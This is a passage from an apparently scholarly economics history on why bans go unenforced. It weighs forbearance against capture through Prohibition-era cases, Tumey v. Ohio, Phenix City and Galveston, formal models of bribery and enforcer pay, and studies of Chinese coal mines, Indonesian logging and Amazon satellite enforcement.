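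This supports forbearance, a rival explanation to capture. A police chief who stops raiding bars because voters are tired of shootings is not applying the law, but he is doing what a police chief under an elected government is normally supposed to do. García-Jimeno quotes a judge in dry Oklahoma who said at the time that nobody could be elected sheriff if voters knew he meant to enforce the liquor law. He also quotes D. Leigh Colvin, a supporter of the ban, who complained in 1926 that it had become "the worst form of local option", with local politicians deciding how far to apply it.

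New York fits the forbearance explanation but not the part about learning. It repealed its Prohibition enforcement act in 1923, before the rise in murders peaked. García-Jimeno attributes the early repeal to the state's large urban population, which had objected to Prohibition from the start.

Estimates of the alcohol market's size are uncertain because they seem to depend a good deal on how one builds the model. In the 2011 draft, supply fell by about 35 per cent at its lowest point, which would have left the market at 65 per cent of its old size. That is higher than the level to which the market recovered in the published model. In both versions, the market shrank and then grew.

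His *Supplement to "The Political Economy of Moral Conflict"* (2016) includes simpler estimates of how a city's homicide rate changed with each year under Prohibition, after allowing for national trends and lasting differences between cities. These estimates are mostly negative at first and positive from about the sixth year to the eleventh, but none of the positive ones is precise enough to rule out zero. The figure of 15 per cent comes from fitting the whole model, so it depends heavily on the model's assumptions, including the one about how residents learn.

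Police budgets also complicate the claim that cities retreated from enforcement. In the same comparisons, police spending per resident was higher under Prohibition from the third year on and stayed higher for more than a decade. If cities did retreat, they must have changed how officers spent their time, which García-Jimeno acknowledges nobody can observe directly.

Drunkenness arrests are an awkward measure for a similar reason. They fall when people drink less, but also when police stop arresting drunks. One of his tests helps with this. Before 1920 some states were dry and others were not, so drinkers in a dry city could often get liquor from across the state line, an example of displacement, the move of a banned activity to a place that allows it. When neighbouring states also went dry, a typical increase in the dry share of the border cut arrests in the city by about 10 per cent. A change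 in a neighbour's law should not alter local policing or tastes, so the supply of alcohol probably did shrink. But the effect is small and uncertain in the 66 cities that the main model uses.

The study also cannot distinguish forbearance from capture, because in its model residents choose the level of enforcement, with no separate role for a bribed policeman. It shows that changing opinion could have produced the pattern. Bribes could also have contributed, and the two probably reinforced each other. An officer paid to ignore a speakeasy (an illegal bar) runs less risk if the voters, the jury and perhaps the judge drink there.

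### A judge paid only when he convicted

Ohio tried to get around reluctant city police by giving other officials a reason to enforce the ban. Its prohibition act of 1920 allowed the mayor of any village to try liquor cases from anywhere in the county, without a jury. The state's lawyers later explained that some city authorities were neglecting their duty and that illegal bars had clustered just outside city limits. The act split fines equally between the state and the village to encourage village officials to act.

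The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) describes how the village of North College Hill used this power. The village had 1,104 residents, while Hamilton County, which contained both the village and Cincinnati, had more than half a million. The village council passed an ordinance that gave 15 per cent of each fine to the deputy marshals who had gathered the evidence, 15 per cent to detectives and 10 per cent to the prosecuting lawyer. The mayor, A. R. Pugh, acted as judge and received court costs on top of his salary only if he found the defendant guilty.

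Between 11 May and 31 December 1923 the court collected more than $20,000 in fines. The state received $8,992.50. The village put $4,471.25 into its general funds and $2,697.25 into a safety fund, together about $6.50 per resident. The prosecutor earned $1,796.50, and the deputies, detectives and other staff shared $2,697.75. Pugh's fees came to $696.35, or roughly $100 a month.

A majority of the village's voters signed a petition against the arrangement. Pugh replied that he would keep the liquor court going if the village needed the money and close it if not. An official following his voters would have closed it. Here money for the office outweighed the voters' wishes and favoured enforcement.

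Officers arrested the defendant, Tumey, at White Oak, outside the village but in the same county, for possessing liquor. Pugh fined him $100, the minimum, and ordered him held until he paid. Prisoners at the time worked off their fines at 60 cents a day, so a man with no money would have spent more than five months in jail. Pugh received $12 for convicting Tumey.

The Anti-Saloon League had campaigned for Prohibition, and its leading lawyer, Wayne Wheeler, helped defend the system before the Supreme Court. Ohio argued that the fees were too small to sway a judge and that other states paid minor judges in the same way, as seven states still did. In March 1927 the court ruled against Ohio. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that a trial is unfair if the procedure might tempt "the average man as a judge" to convict without enough proof. He objected to the $12 the mayor received and to the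 mayor's responsibility for the village's finances.

In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the mayor of Xenia to try liquor cases because he received a fixed salary and no fees, and a manager ran the town. In 1972 the Court ruled against another Ohio mayor's court because the mayor was responsible for village revenue.

Paying for convictions endangers innocent people, and it also affects which guilty people get caught. A detective paid 15 per cent earns most from defendants who are easy to find and able to pay, and the organisers of the trade were hard to find and hard to convict. The village also had a reason not to end drinking in the county, because its income came from people who broke the law. The Brazilian naval judge who earned a share of the bounty on captured slave ships had a similar bias, though towards freeing people. Economists later studied how to pay enforcers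 so that they neither sell protection nor invent offences.

### Phenix City and Galveston

The Twenty-first Amendment ended national Prohibition in December 1933, but gambling remained illegal in most states. Some towns depended on it for income anyway. In Phenix City, Alabama, and Galveston, Texas, casinos operated for decades with little interference from local police, until the state governments closed them.

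Phenix City faces Columbus, Georgia, across the Chattahoochee River, and soldiers from nearby Fort Benning kept its gambling houses and brothels busy. In 1954 Albert Patterson, a local lawyer who had promised to clean up the town, won the Democratic nomination for state attorney general, which practically guaranteed election in Alabama at that time. On 18 June a gunman shot him dead near his office.

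The following month Governor Gordon Persons declared martial rule. The Alabama National Guard took over from the city police and the sheriff's department, disarmed their officers and raided the gambling houses. The state brought in a judge and prosecutors from outside the county, and a special grand jury issued hundreds of indictments. In 1955 a jury in Birmingham convicted the chief deputy sheriff, Albert Fuller, of Patterson's murder. The Guard had left by then, and the old gambling district did not come back.

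This case comes close to the test for capture. Gambling had been illegal all along, and the soldiers across the river still wanted to gamble, but enforcement rose as soon as the Guard replaced the local force. A shortage of officers may have played some part, since the Guard brought more men, but it does not explain why the local force had left such conspicuous businesses open. Forbearance is also hard to reconcile with Fuller's conviction, which shows that at least one senior local officer was willing to kill to stop a reformer.

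Galveston was less violent, and its residents were more attached to the trade because the casinos brought visitors and jobs. The Maceo family ran the best-known clubs on the island, including the Balinese Room. The county sheriff, Frank Biaggne, once said he had not raided the Balinese Room because it was a private club and he was not a member.

Will Wilson became attorney general of Texas in 1957 and went after Galveston's casinos that year. He used court injunctions, which let him close premises without first getting a Galveston jury to convict anyone. The Texas Rangers, a state police force, raided and watched the clubs. The large casinos closed for good, and the island lost much of its tourist trade.

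Wilson answered to voters across Texas, few of whom depended on the island's casinos. His success is therefore consistent with either explanation of the sheriff's earlier inaction, whether he was protecting the owners or his neighbours' jobs. The operators could also move to Nevada, which had legalised casinos in 1931.

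## Economists model the enforcer who can be bought, 1971–2016

The mayor of North College Hill earned money by enforcing the law, while the sheriff of Galveston had reason not to enforce it, and both acted on those incentives. Until the 1970s, many economists paid little attention to such incentives. They assumed that governments regulate to protect the public and blamed poor enforcement on the failings of particular officials. Economists and political scientists then began to model officials who weigh their own gains and losses. Most of these models are simple enough to work through with small numbers.

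### Regulation as something an industry obtains

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly that industry. Businesses want things that only a government can provide, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors. In return, they offer political parties votes and money. Everyone else loses, but usually too little to make it worth finding out about the policy and fighting it.

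Stigler accepted that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whisky, harms the industry it applies to, but he thought such cases exceptional. A banned industry did not ask for the ban, but it can still seek favours in how officials enforce it. If police close new casinos and leave old ones alone, the ban protects the old casinos from competition. The scam worker in Bavet described something similar when he said that police raided small places without a tycoon behind them.

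Stigler thought that very small industries could rarely influence politics unless they had a special advantage, such as being concentrated in a thinly populated district. Casino towns like Prum fit that description.

He tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks and tighter in states where the average railway haul was short, which put trucks in more direct competition with trains. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

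Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the state results also have an innocent explanation. Sparsely populated states have longer railway hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there.

They also think that Stigler's "as a rule" exaggerates the power of business. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States removed many of the barriers to competition that his theory predicts industries will defend. It had also passed environmental laws that industry opposed. If businesses often lose, we need separate evidence of capture each time a ban fails. Stigler also drew little distinction between legislators and the officials who work under them. If their interests differ, a legislature may sincerely want a ban that its inspectors have reason to ignore.

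He saw no point in preaching to regulators. He wrote that getting a different kind of railway commission would require changing its political support and no longer rewarding commissioners for serving the railways. Brazil had done something like this in 1850, when it gave slave-trade cases to government-appointed judges who earned more by freeing captives.

### What it costs to keep an official honest

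In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Becker and Stigler argued that an official whose job pays more than he could earn elsewhere has something to lose by taking a bribe.

The economist Benjamin Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out the model in a few lines. An official earns a wage w and could earn v in another job. Someone offers him a bribe b. If he takes it, there is a probability p that the government catches him, and he then loses both the job and the bribe and earns v. Otherwise he keeps w + b. On average, taking the bribe gives him

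pv + (1 − p)(w + b)

while refusing it gives him w. He stays honest if w is at least as large as the first amount. Subtracting (1 − p)w from both sides and dividing by p gives the honesty condition:

w ≥ v + b(1 − p)/p

Suppose an official could earn 100 in another job and is offered a bribe of 50. If the chance of detection is 0.1, the government must pay him at least 550 to keep him honest. If the chance is 0.5, a wage of 150 is enough.

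Few governments would pay a policeman more than five times what he could earn elsewhere. Becker and Stigler suggested selling him the job. In the first example, he would pay a fee of 450 for the job and, if he kept it, earn the fee back through his wage. In theory, the government could save money on audits by making them very rare and charging a very large fee. Olken notes that high entry fees would tempt the government to dismiss people without cause.

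Becker and Stigler also favoured more private enforcement of the law. In reply, *The Private Enforcement of Law* argued that private enforcement is clearly better than public enforcement in fewer cases than they believed. The detectives of North College Hill, who took 15 per cent of each fine, show one of the risks.

Many officials would also feel bad about taking a bribe. In *Corruption in Developing Countries*, Olken and Pande (2012) account for this by subtracting an amount, d, from the value of a bribe to an official who takes it and gets away with it. If d is 30, a bribe of 50 is worth only 20 to him, and the wage needed to keep him honest at a detection rate of 0.1 falls from 550 to 280. But where officials can make money from bribes, people with few scruples have the most to gain from becoming officials. A police force with a long history of bribery may therefore be harder to keep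 honest than one without that history, even with the same pay and supervision.

The honesty condition covers bribes but not the lawful benefits that an official may get from a banned trade. The following extension is an illustration and not part of Becker and Stigler's model. Let L be a lawful local benefit that the official receives if he leaves the trade alone, and keeps even if he loses his job. It might be rent from casino workers who lodge in his house. Ignoring the ban now gives him pv + (1 − p)(w + b) + L, so the wage needed becomes

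v + [(1 − p)b + L]/p

The table shows the wage needed when v is 100.

| Chance of detection and dismissal | Bribe of 50 only | Bribe of 50 and local benefit of 20 | Local benefit of 20 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 550 | 750 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 190 | 140 |
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 120 |

When detection is certain, the official loses the bribe but keeps the local benefit, so the government must pay him 20 more than he could earn elsewhere.

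Anti-bribery measures don't remove L. Investigators can trace a bribe, confiscate it and prosecute the person who paid it, but they can't do the same with rent from casino workers, because neither the workers nor their landlord broke the law.

The last column assumes that the government detects and dismisses officials for failing to enforce the ban, even if they took no bribe. If investigators look only for bribes, an official who takes none can ignore the trade at no risk, so for him p is zero and no wage is high enough to make him act. The government would have to punish the failure to enforce, as Cambodia threatened to do in July 2025, or appoint someone who does not benefit from the trade.

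The model also assumes that the people who catch and dismiss officials are themselves honest. Olken considers what happens if the chance of detection, p, falls as more officials become corrupt. In his example, p equals 1 − c, where c is the share of officials who are corrupt. With a wage of 150 and the other numbers as before, an official gains by taking the bribe once more than half of his colleagues take bribes too. Two police forces with the same pay and laws could therefore end up with one honest and the other corrupt. A short crackdown could also have a lasting effect if it brought the corrupt share below half.

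### Officials who compete or collude

In the honesty condition, the size of the bribe is fixed. In *Corruption* (1993), Shleifer and Vishny argued that the structure of government strongly influences the level of corruption. Olken and Pande explain that in this model, the size of a bribe depends on how many officials a person must pay and whether those officials work together.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 ships want to land illegal cargo, and each increase of 1 in the total bribe per ship deters one ship. One official in control of all landings would charge 50 per ship. Fifty ships would land, and he would collect 2,500.

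If each ship instead needed permission from both a harbourmaster and a police chief, who set their bribes separately, each official would charge about 33. The total bribe would be about 67, and only 33 ships would land. The two officials would collect about 2,200 between them, less than the single official would, because each ignores the income the other loses when his own bribe deters ships.

If ships can instead choose between two harbours, each with its own official, the officials will undercut each other until the bribe is close to zero. Nearly all 100 ships will then land.

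An honest business that needs several permits fares worst when many officials each demand a separate bribe. Shleifer and Vishny concluded that corruption is very high under weak governments that don't control their agencies. Separate bribes weaken a ban least, however, because they deter the most trade.

Cuba may have resembled the case with a single official, if contemporaries were right that the captain-general took a set payment for each captive and lower officials took smaller sums. Brazil before 1850 may have been closer to the case of competing harbours, because traders could choose among many beaches with different local justices.

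Olken and Pande simplify the model by assuming that the number and size of the bribes an official takes do not affect his risk of being caught. This seems doubtful, because each additional person who pays him is another possible witness. If the risk rises with the number of bribes, officials will sell fewer permissions at higher prices. They may also prefer a few large operators whom they trust, which would protect those operators from smaller competitors.

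### Which level of government is easier to capture

Reformers who move enforcement from local to national officials usually assume that the industry has less influence over the national government. One argument for this, which goes back to James Madison, is that a single faction can dominate a small community more easily than a large one. Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee examined the assumption in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000).

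In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, two parties compete for votes. Some voters judge the parties by their policies, while others respond to campaign spending, which an interest group can fund. Local government is easier for the group to capture if local voters are less well informed than voters nationally, or if the group is better organised locally. These conditions need not hold, so the theory leaves open whether local or national government is easier to capture. Holland, for example, notes that compulsory voting in Lima and Santiago reduces the risk that special interests dominate local politics through low turnout.

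Bardhan and Mookherjee treat informed voters as a check on the interest group, but that may be wrong in a region that depends on the banned activity. Voters in a casino town may understand what the casino does and still want the police to leave it alone. Better information would then not strengthen enforcement.

Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman added competition between regions in *State Corroding Federalism* (2004). Regional governments can attract investment by protecting firms from central taxes and regulations. The region gets the investment, while the harm from a weaker central government is spread across the whole country.

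Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country has ten provinces with one firm in each. Each firm brings its province 30 in wages and taxes. If a province lets a firm break a national rule, the firm does 50 of damage, spread evenly across the country, so each province bears 5. If every province enforces the rule, each gains 30. If one province stops enforcing it and attracts two more firms, that province receives 90 and bears only 15 of the damage. The other provinces therefore have reason to copy it. Once all ten have stopped enforcing the rule, the firms spread out again, and each province receives 30 but bears 50 of damage. A province that went back to enforcing the rule alone would lose its firm and still bear its share of the damage done by firms elsewhere.

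This argument depends on firms being able to move. If a business needs a particular port or border crossing, its province doesn't have to compete with other provinces to keep it. The province might still protect the business to save jobs, but the central government could enforce the rule there without driving the business to another province.

### When enforcement makes an illegal trade richer

Enforcement can also increase the amount of money in an illegal trade. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) explain how in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, using drugs as their main example. When police arrest smugglers and seize drugs, supplying the drugs costs more and the price rises. If demand is inelastic, meaning that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises, buyers spend more in total. Becker and colleagues cite evidence that a 10 per cent rise in the price of drugs reduces consumption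 by about 5 per cent, which increases total spending by about 5 per cent.

This extra spending does not raise sellers' expected profit, because in the model they compete until the price just covers their costs, including the expected cost of seizures and punishment. But sellers who escape punishment earn more.

Suppose it costs 10 to supply a unit, police seize one unit in five, and the fine for each seized unit is 40. A seller who ships five units spends 50 on supply and 40 on the fine, so he must sell the remaining four for 22.5 each to break even. If the fine doubles to 80, the price rises to 32.5. A seller the police never catch makes 12.5 a unit under the lower fine and 22.5 under the higher one.

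These figures also suggest how much police protection is worth, although this inference goes beyond the model. A seller could pay up to 12.5 a unit for reliable protection under the lower fine and 22.5 under the higher one, as long as most of his competitors had none and the price still covered their losses. If the bribe in the honesty condition rose by the same proportion, from 50 to 90, the wage needed at a detection rate of 0.1 would rise from 550 to 910. Harsher penalties for traders can therefore make it harder to keep the police honest, unless the government also watches the police more closely. Flamini, Jahanshahi and Mohaddes (2018), in *Illegal Drugs and Public Corruption*, link the arrival of crack cocaine in California to a rise in corruption, which they attribute to the drug's high profits. But they argue that strict enforcement reduces those profits, so their finding does not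 show that harsher penalties corrupt the police.

The result changes if demand is elastic, meaning buyers cut their purchases by a larger percentage than the price rises. Enforcement then reduces total spending on the trade, leaving less money for bribes. Demand in one town is likely to be elastic if buyers can easily go to another. If police raids double the price of gambling in one town and the next town allows casinos, most gamblers will probably go to the casinos instead.

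Becker and colleagues use their model to argue against some bans. They find that legalising and taxing a product can reduce consumption more than the best level of enforcement under a ban would, even if some producers go underground to avoid the tax.

### Votes and forbearance

Holland argues that politicians choose forbearance because enforcement loses them votes as well as costing money. When police clear unlicensed stalls from a pavement, they take away people's livelihoods. She estimates that free use of the street saved a vendor in Lima about $1,560 a year in rent. One of the city's largest welfare programmes gave poor families $115 each. Politicians who tolerate vendors can therefore provide a large benefit that never appears in a budget.

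Vendors made up at most 8 per cent of voters in the districts Holland studied, too few to decide an election on their own. But other poor residents could buy cheaper goods from them and sell on the street themselves if they lost their jobs. These residents might also take a politician's tolerance of vendors as a sign that he was on their side. In a survey in Bogotá, 48 per cent of poor residents approved of unlicensed street vending, compared with 5 per cent of upper-class residents.

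If politicians tolerate vendors to win votes, enforcement should depend on who elects the official in charge. Holland compared 89 districts in three capital cities. In Lima and Santiago, each district elects its own mayor, while in Bogotá the city's mayor appoints the district administrators. After allowing for district budgets and other differences, she found that poor districts carried out 78 per cent fewer enforcement operations per vendor than richer ones in Lima, and 73 per cent fewer in Santiago. In Bogotá, a district's poverty made no difference to the number of operations per vendor.

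A shortage of money does not explain this pattern well. The pattern also suggests that central control can free enforcement from the wishes of local voters. But the city's mayor still depends on voters, which is why operations against vendors in Bogotá fell sharply when Garzón replaced Mockus.

Elections also change the honesty condition. Becker and Stigler's official can lose his job only by taking a bribe, whereas an elected official can also lose his by enforcing an unpopular law. As a further illustration, let r be the chance that enforcing the ban costs him his job. If p is larger than r, the wage needed becomes

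v + [(1 − p)b + L]/(p − r)

With p at 0.5, b at 50 and L at 20, the wage needed was 190. If r is 0.4, it rises to 550. If r is as large as p, no wage is enough, because higher pay also gives the official more to lose by angering his voters.

Holland's theory depends on politicians' fear of losing their seats. One district mayor in Lima told her that after long enough in politics "you can become bold because you don't need the vendors anymore". Forbearance should therefore be less common where officials hold safe seats or do not face election. If such officials still do not enforce the law, capture or incapacity becomes a more likely explanation.

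She also limits the theory to offences that benefit the poor more than the rich, such as squatting and stealing electricity. It applies less well to a casino or a coffee estate, where tolerance saves poor people's jobs but also protects a rich owner.

### If the industry captures the centre

Returning enforcement to the central government works best when the new official has no stake in the banned trade. A judge from the capital is unlikely to have tenants who work at the casino, and he doesn't need the town's votes, so his L and r may be close to zero. But this advantage can disappear if the industry has also captured the central government.

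In the honesty condition, p depends on superiors being willing to catch and dismiss corrupt officials. If a minister protects the industry, p falls for everyone under him. At a detection rate of 0.01, an official would have to be paid a wage of 5,050 to turn down a bribe of 50. Sending more inspectors may not help, because they may take a share of the bribes, as Olken and Pande warn. The minister can also dismiss officials who do enforce the ban. Madrid's recall of Pezuela from Cuba removed such an official, whether or not anyone in Madrid had taken a bribe.

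Moving enforcement from local officials to a captured central government can weaken a ban. Suppose the industry controls officials in four of a country's ten districts. Under local enforcement, the other six can still apply the ban, even if some of the trade moves to the four. Under central control, one captured minister can stop enforcement in all ten. He can also coordinate the bribes. In the shipping example, replacing two officials who set their bribes separately with one who controls all landings would raise illegal landings from 33 to 50.

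A central government may also depend on a banned trade in lawful ways. When a trade is as large as Cuba's slave trade or Cambodia's scam industry, ministers may worry that the country would lose jobs and revenue without it. An official from the capital then has reason to protect the trade, even if he has no ties to the town where it operates, because his superiors do not want it to end.

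## Coal mines, forests and air monitors put the theory to the test, 1998–2022

Capture is easiest to test when an enforcer's stake changes and little else does. Economists have looked for such changes in China, Indonesia and Brazil. These countries had limited coal mining, logging or factory smoke rather than banning them outright, and local officials had reasons to ignore the limits.

### Chinese coal mines under provincial control

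China had 94 "key state" coal mines, which produced nearly half of its coal in 2003. Until 1998 a ministry in Beijing ran them and supervised their safety. They were losing money, and in March 1998 the central government handed them to the provinces. Each provincial government then collected taxes from mines whose safety it was responsible for supervising. In February 2001 Beijing set up a State Administration of Coal Mine Safety and took back the supervision, but the provinces continued to manage the mines.

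Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, used these two reforms to study collusion between officials and mines. An earlier version, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), covers 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005 and begins with a model in which a mine can use a safe method or a cheaper, dangerous one. To use the dangerous method, the mine bribes the local government for permission. The lower cost also leads the mine to produce more coal, which raises tax revenue. If an accident exposes the deal, the official loses his future income.

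An invented example shows why the tax matters. Suppose dangerous mining raises a mine's annual tax bill from 100 to 160. By allowing it, an official runs a 5 per cent chance of losing future income worth 400, so his expected loss is 20. Suppose also that he values the province's revenue as his own. If the province keeps a tenth of the tax, it gains 6, and he needs a bribe of at least 14 to agree. If it keeps six-tenths, it gains 36, and he would allow dangerous mining without a bribe.

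Safety supervision can affect deaths quickly because many accidents result from decisions made the same day. In 2010, a gas explosion killed 32 miners in Henan province after gas had been above the permitted level for 22 hours and managers had ignored the warning.

The mines averaged 2.45 deaths per million tonnes of coal over the whole period. The rate was 1.0 to 1.3 deaths higher under provincial control, an increase of about half the average, although the estimates are imprecise. Higher production does not explain the increase, since death rates tended to be lower where output was higher.

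The provinces may simply have been worse than the ministry at supervising mines, so Jia and Nie looked for collusion by examining each province's vice-governor responsible for industrial safety. About 43 per cent of these vice-governors were natives of the province they served. An illegal deal requires trust, and a native official has had longer to form the necessary friendships.

From 1998 to 2000, when the provinces supervised the mines, provinces with a native vice-governor had about four more deaths per million tonnes of coal than the others. The average at the time was 3.3. There had been no clear difference in 1996 and 1997, and the gap mostly disappeared after Beijing resumed supervision in 2001. Zhejiang had an exceptionally high death rate in 1998, but without that observation the gap is still roughly 2 to 3.6 deaths per million tonnes in each of the three years.

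An official's birthplace does not change the number of inspectors or the demand for coal, so this comparison distinguishes collusion from incapacity better than the overall rise in deaths does. It can't tell bribery from other local ties, because a native vice-governor might also protect a mine that employs his cousins. Jia and Nie note that natives might care more about local miners or hide deaths more easily. Either would make the measured gap too small.

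The study's main weakness is its small number of provinces. When Jia and Nie allowed for correlation between years within the same province, their main estimates were significant only at around the 10 per cent level. The extra deaths also came mainly from deadlier accidents. Provinces under local supervision had about 26 more deaths a year when the vice-governor was a native, compared with an overall average of 31. But they had only two to four more accidents, compared with an average of about 19, and most of those estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. A few large explosions could have influenced the result, or officials may have hidden smaller accidents.

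The evidence that recentralising enforcement reduced deaths is also weaker than the evidence that handing enforcement to the provinces increased them. The death rate in 1998–2000 was about 1.8 per million tonnes higher than in the years before, but only 0.7 to 0.9 higher than in the years after, a difference that could be due to chance. The claim in the published abstract is only that decentralisation "is correlated with" higher death rates.

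Research on individual companies supports the case for collusion. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied publicly listed Chinese industrial companies and counted a company as connected if a senior executive had held a high municipal government post. From 2008 to 2013, according to NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*, connected companies had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at unconnected companies. The more careful estimates in Fisman's *The Mortality cost of political connections* put the death rate at connected companies at two to three times the rate at unconnected ones. The same company also tends to have a higher death rate when it is connected than when it is not, so the difference isn't only due to connected companies being in more dangerous industries.

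Connected companies that had no deaths were reported for major safety violations less often, which suggests that inspectors were ignoring violations. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion. But a company planning to take more risks might hire a former official for protection, so the connection may not have caused all the extra deaths.

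### The order to give up mine shares

In August 2005, after a mine disaster in Guangdong province, China's cabinet, the State Council, ordered officials and managers of state-owned enterprises to give up their financial interests in coal mines by 22 September, except for shares bought on a public stock exchange. The order was an attempt to directly remove enforcers' financial stake in the mines.

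Officials' stakes in mines could be very profitable. China Daily (2006) reported that Li Guojun, deputy head of a police branch in Tangshan, invested 500,000 yuan in a mine in July 2002 and received 600,000 yuan in bonuses over the next three years. Prosecutors later investigated his role in an accident at a nearby mine that killed more than 100 people.

Compliance was slow. Four days after the deadline, the work safety administration announced that 497 officials had sold their stakes, according to *Official Compliance with State Council Coal Mine Divestiture Order Is Mixed* (2005), by the CECC, a US government commission that monitors China. The CECC's *Xinjiang Officials Apparently Ignore State Council Directive to Divest Interests in Coal* (2005) reports that officials in Xinjiang had not sold and that the regional government extended the deadline. By November, officials and managers across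 the country had reported investments of 653 million yuan and withdrawn 473 million, according to figures published by China Labour Bulletin.

By September 2006, 5,357 people had declared mine stakes worth 755 million yuan and withdrawn 709 million, or 94 per cent. These totals can mislead because they include only the stakes that people declared or investigators found. In Shanxi, a leading coal province, investigators identified 950 officials with illegal mine shares worth 155 million yuan, according to CECC's *Shanxi Authorities Arrest 293 Officials for Illegal Coal Mine*. The province made 871 of them (92 per cent) sell, but their sales came to only 62 million yuan, or 40 per cent of the money. Some officials had put their shares in the names of friends and relatives.

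Coal-mine deaths in the first eight months of 2006 were 25.5 per cent lower than a year earlier. The government was also closing dangerous mines at the time, so the share sales may not explain the fall. But CECC's *Government Program to Shut Dangerous Coal Mines Proceeds Slowly, Results Mixed* cites official figures from early 2006 showing that only 2,157 of the 5,001 mines ordered to close had done so.

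The death figures were also unreliable. China Labour Bulletin cites official counts of more than 6,000 coal-mine deaths a year, but a mainland official told the organisation in 2004 that the true number might be as high as 20,000. Before 2004, compensation for a death was usually between 10,000 and 50,000 yuan. Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry* explains that owners could easily pay families such sums to stay quiet. Officials of the new central safety administration faced corruption charges in Shanxi in 2006, so taking supervision away from the provinces had not removed the temptation.

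A later anti-corruption campaign gives somewhat better evidence. After 2013, President Xi Jinping's government increased the risk of punishment for corrupt officials throughout China. In *Anti-corruption, safety compliance and coal mine deaths*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used provincial records from 2004 to 2017 and found that coal mine death rates fell significantly more in provinces more exposed to the campaign, which fits the honesty condition.

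Reduced corruption explains only part of the long improvement in mine safety, however. *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* attributes an important part of it to economic development, changes in the labour market and the health of the coal industry, but credits government policy with much of the improvement's speed and size.

### New districts and illegal logging in Indonesia

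President Soeharto governed Indonesia from Jakarta for three decades. After he fell in 1998, the country gave its districts more power, and many of them split into smaller ones. National rules still determined where people could cut timber, but the government relied on local officials to enforce them (Olken 2023, *Political Economy and Conservation*).

*The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics* (Burgess, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) used satellite images to measure forest loss over eight years. The images don't show whether a logger has a permit, but any clearing they show in a forest where the law forbids all logging is illegal. The districts split at different times, so the researchers could compare forest loss as the number of districts changed.

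Adding districts increased deforestation and lowered prices in local wood markets. Burgess and colleagues explain this with the Cournot model of competition, in which each seller chooses how much to sell and the total determines the price. In their account, the sellers are district officials, who profit from the timber they allow loggers to remove.

Suppose, for illustration, that the price of a truckload of timber is 100 − Q, where Q is the total number of truckloads, and that officials collect the whole price. A district that allows q truckloads earns q(100 − Q). One more truckload brings in about 100 − Q but lowers the price of the district's other truckloads by 1 each, a loss of q. The district therefore stops adding truckloads when

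100 − Q = q

With n identical districts, Q equals nq, so each district allows 100/(n + 1) truckloads.

| Districts | Total truckloads | Price per truckload | Officials' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |

A district that is the only seller of timber limits logging to keep the price high. When several districts sell timber, each ignores how its extra timber lowers the others' income, so together they allow more logging and earn less.

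In the shipping example based on Shleifer and Vishny's model, a second official reduced illegal landings because every ship needed permission from both officials. Loggers can choose between districts, so here a second official increases illegal truckloads from 50 to 67. Dividing power among more officials can weaken a ban, even if none of them is more corrupt than the official they replaced.

Wood prices fell, which helps rule out demand as the explanation for the increased logging, because prices should have risen if buyers had wanted more timber. The weakest point in this argument is that a new district may also have had an inexperienced or understaffed forest office, which could have allowed more logging and lowered prices without competition for bribes.

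Illegal logging rose sharply in the years before local elections. A lack of staff is a weaker explanation for this pattern, because a shortage of forest guards is unlikely to follow the election calendar. Incumbents may have needed campaign money from loggers, which would be capture, or the votes of people who made their living from logging, which would be forbearance, but satellite images cannot show which.

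Burgess and colleagues also compared logging with the revenue that districts received from oil and gas. In the short run, districts with more of this revenue had less illegal logging, perhaps because officials had another source of money. The difference disappeared over time as new politicians took office, possibly because richer districts attracted candidates who wanted both sources of income. If so, giving a dependent region money to replace income from a banned trade may improve enforcement only for a while.

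### Satellite alerts in the Brazilian Amazon

Distance and local interests also made Brazil's rules on clearing the Amazon forest hard to enforce. Some mayors and their donors owned farms or ranches, and federal inspectors had to cover an enormous area. An annual satellite survey measured the damage, but the people responsible had usually left by the time the results arrived.

In 2004 Brazil introduced DETER, a satellite system that detects new forest clearings in near real time. It sends alerts to Ibama, the federal environmental agency, which can send inspectors while the clearing is still going on to fine the people responsible and seize their equipment. A mayor doesn't have to report the clearing or approve the inspection.

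The effect of these inspections is hard to measure because inspectors go where people are clearing forest. Fines are therefore most common where deforestation is worst, and a simple comparison might make them look harmful. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) avoids this problem by using differences in cloud cover. DETER cannot detect clearing through clouds, so a cloudy municipality produces fewer alerts and receives fewer inspections for reasons unrelated to its farmers' plans. If it then loses more forest than similar municipalities with clear skies, weaker enforcement is the likely cause.

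They found that monitoring and enforcement reduced deforestation. An early version of the study, *Command and Control*, estimated that clearing from 2007 to 2011 was 75 per cent lower than it would have been without fines.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Climate Policy Initiative's *How better monitoring and law enforcement saved 60000 km2 of the Amazon* gives the saving in its title. Official figures show that people cleared about 45,000 square kilometres in those five years. If the 60,000 covers the same years, enforcement prevented about 57 per cent of the clearing that would otherwise have happened, not 75.

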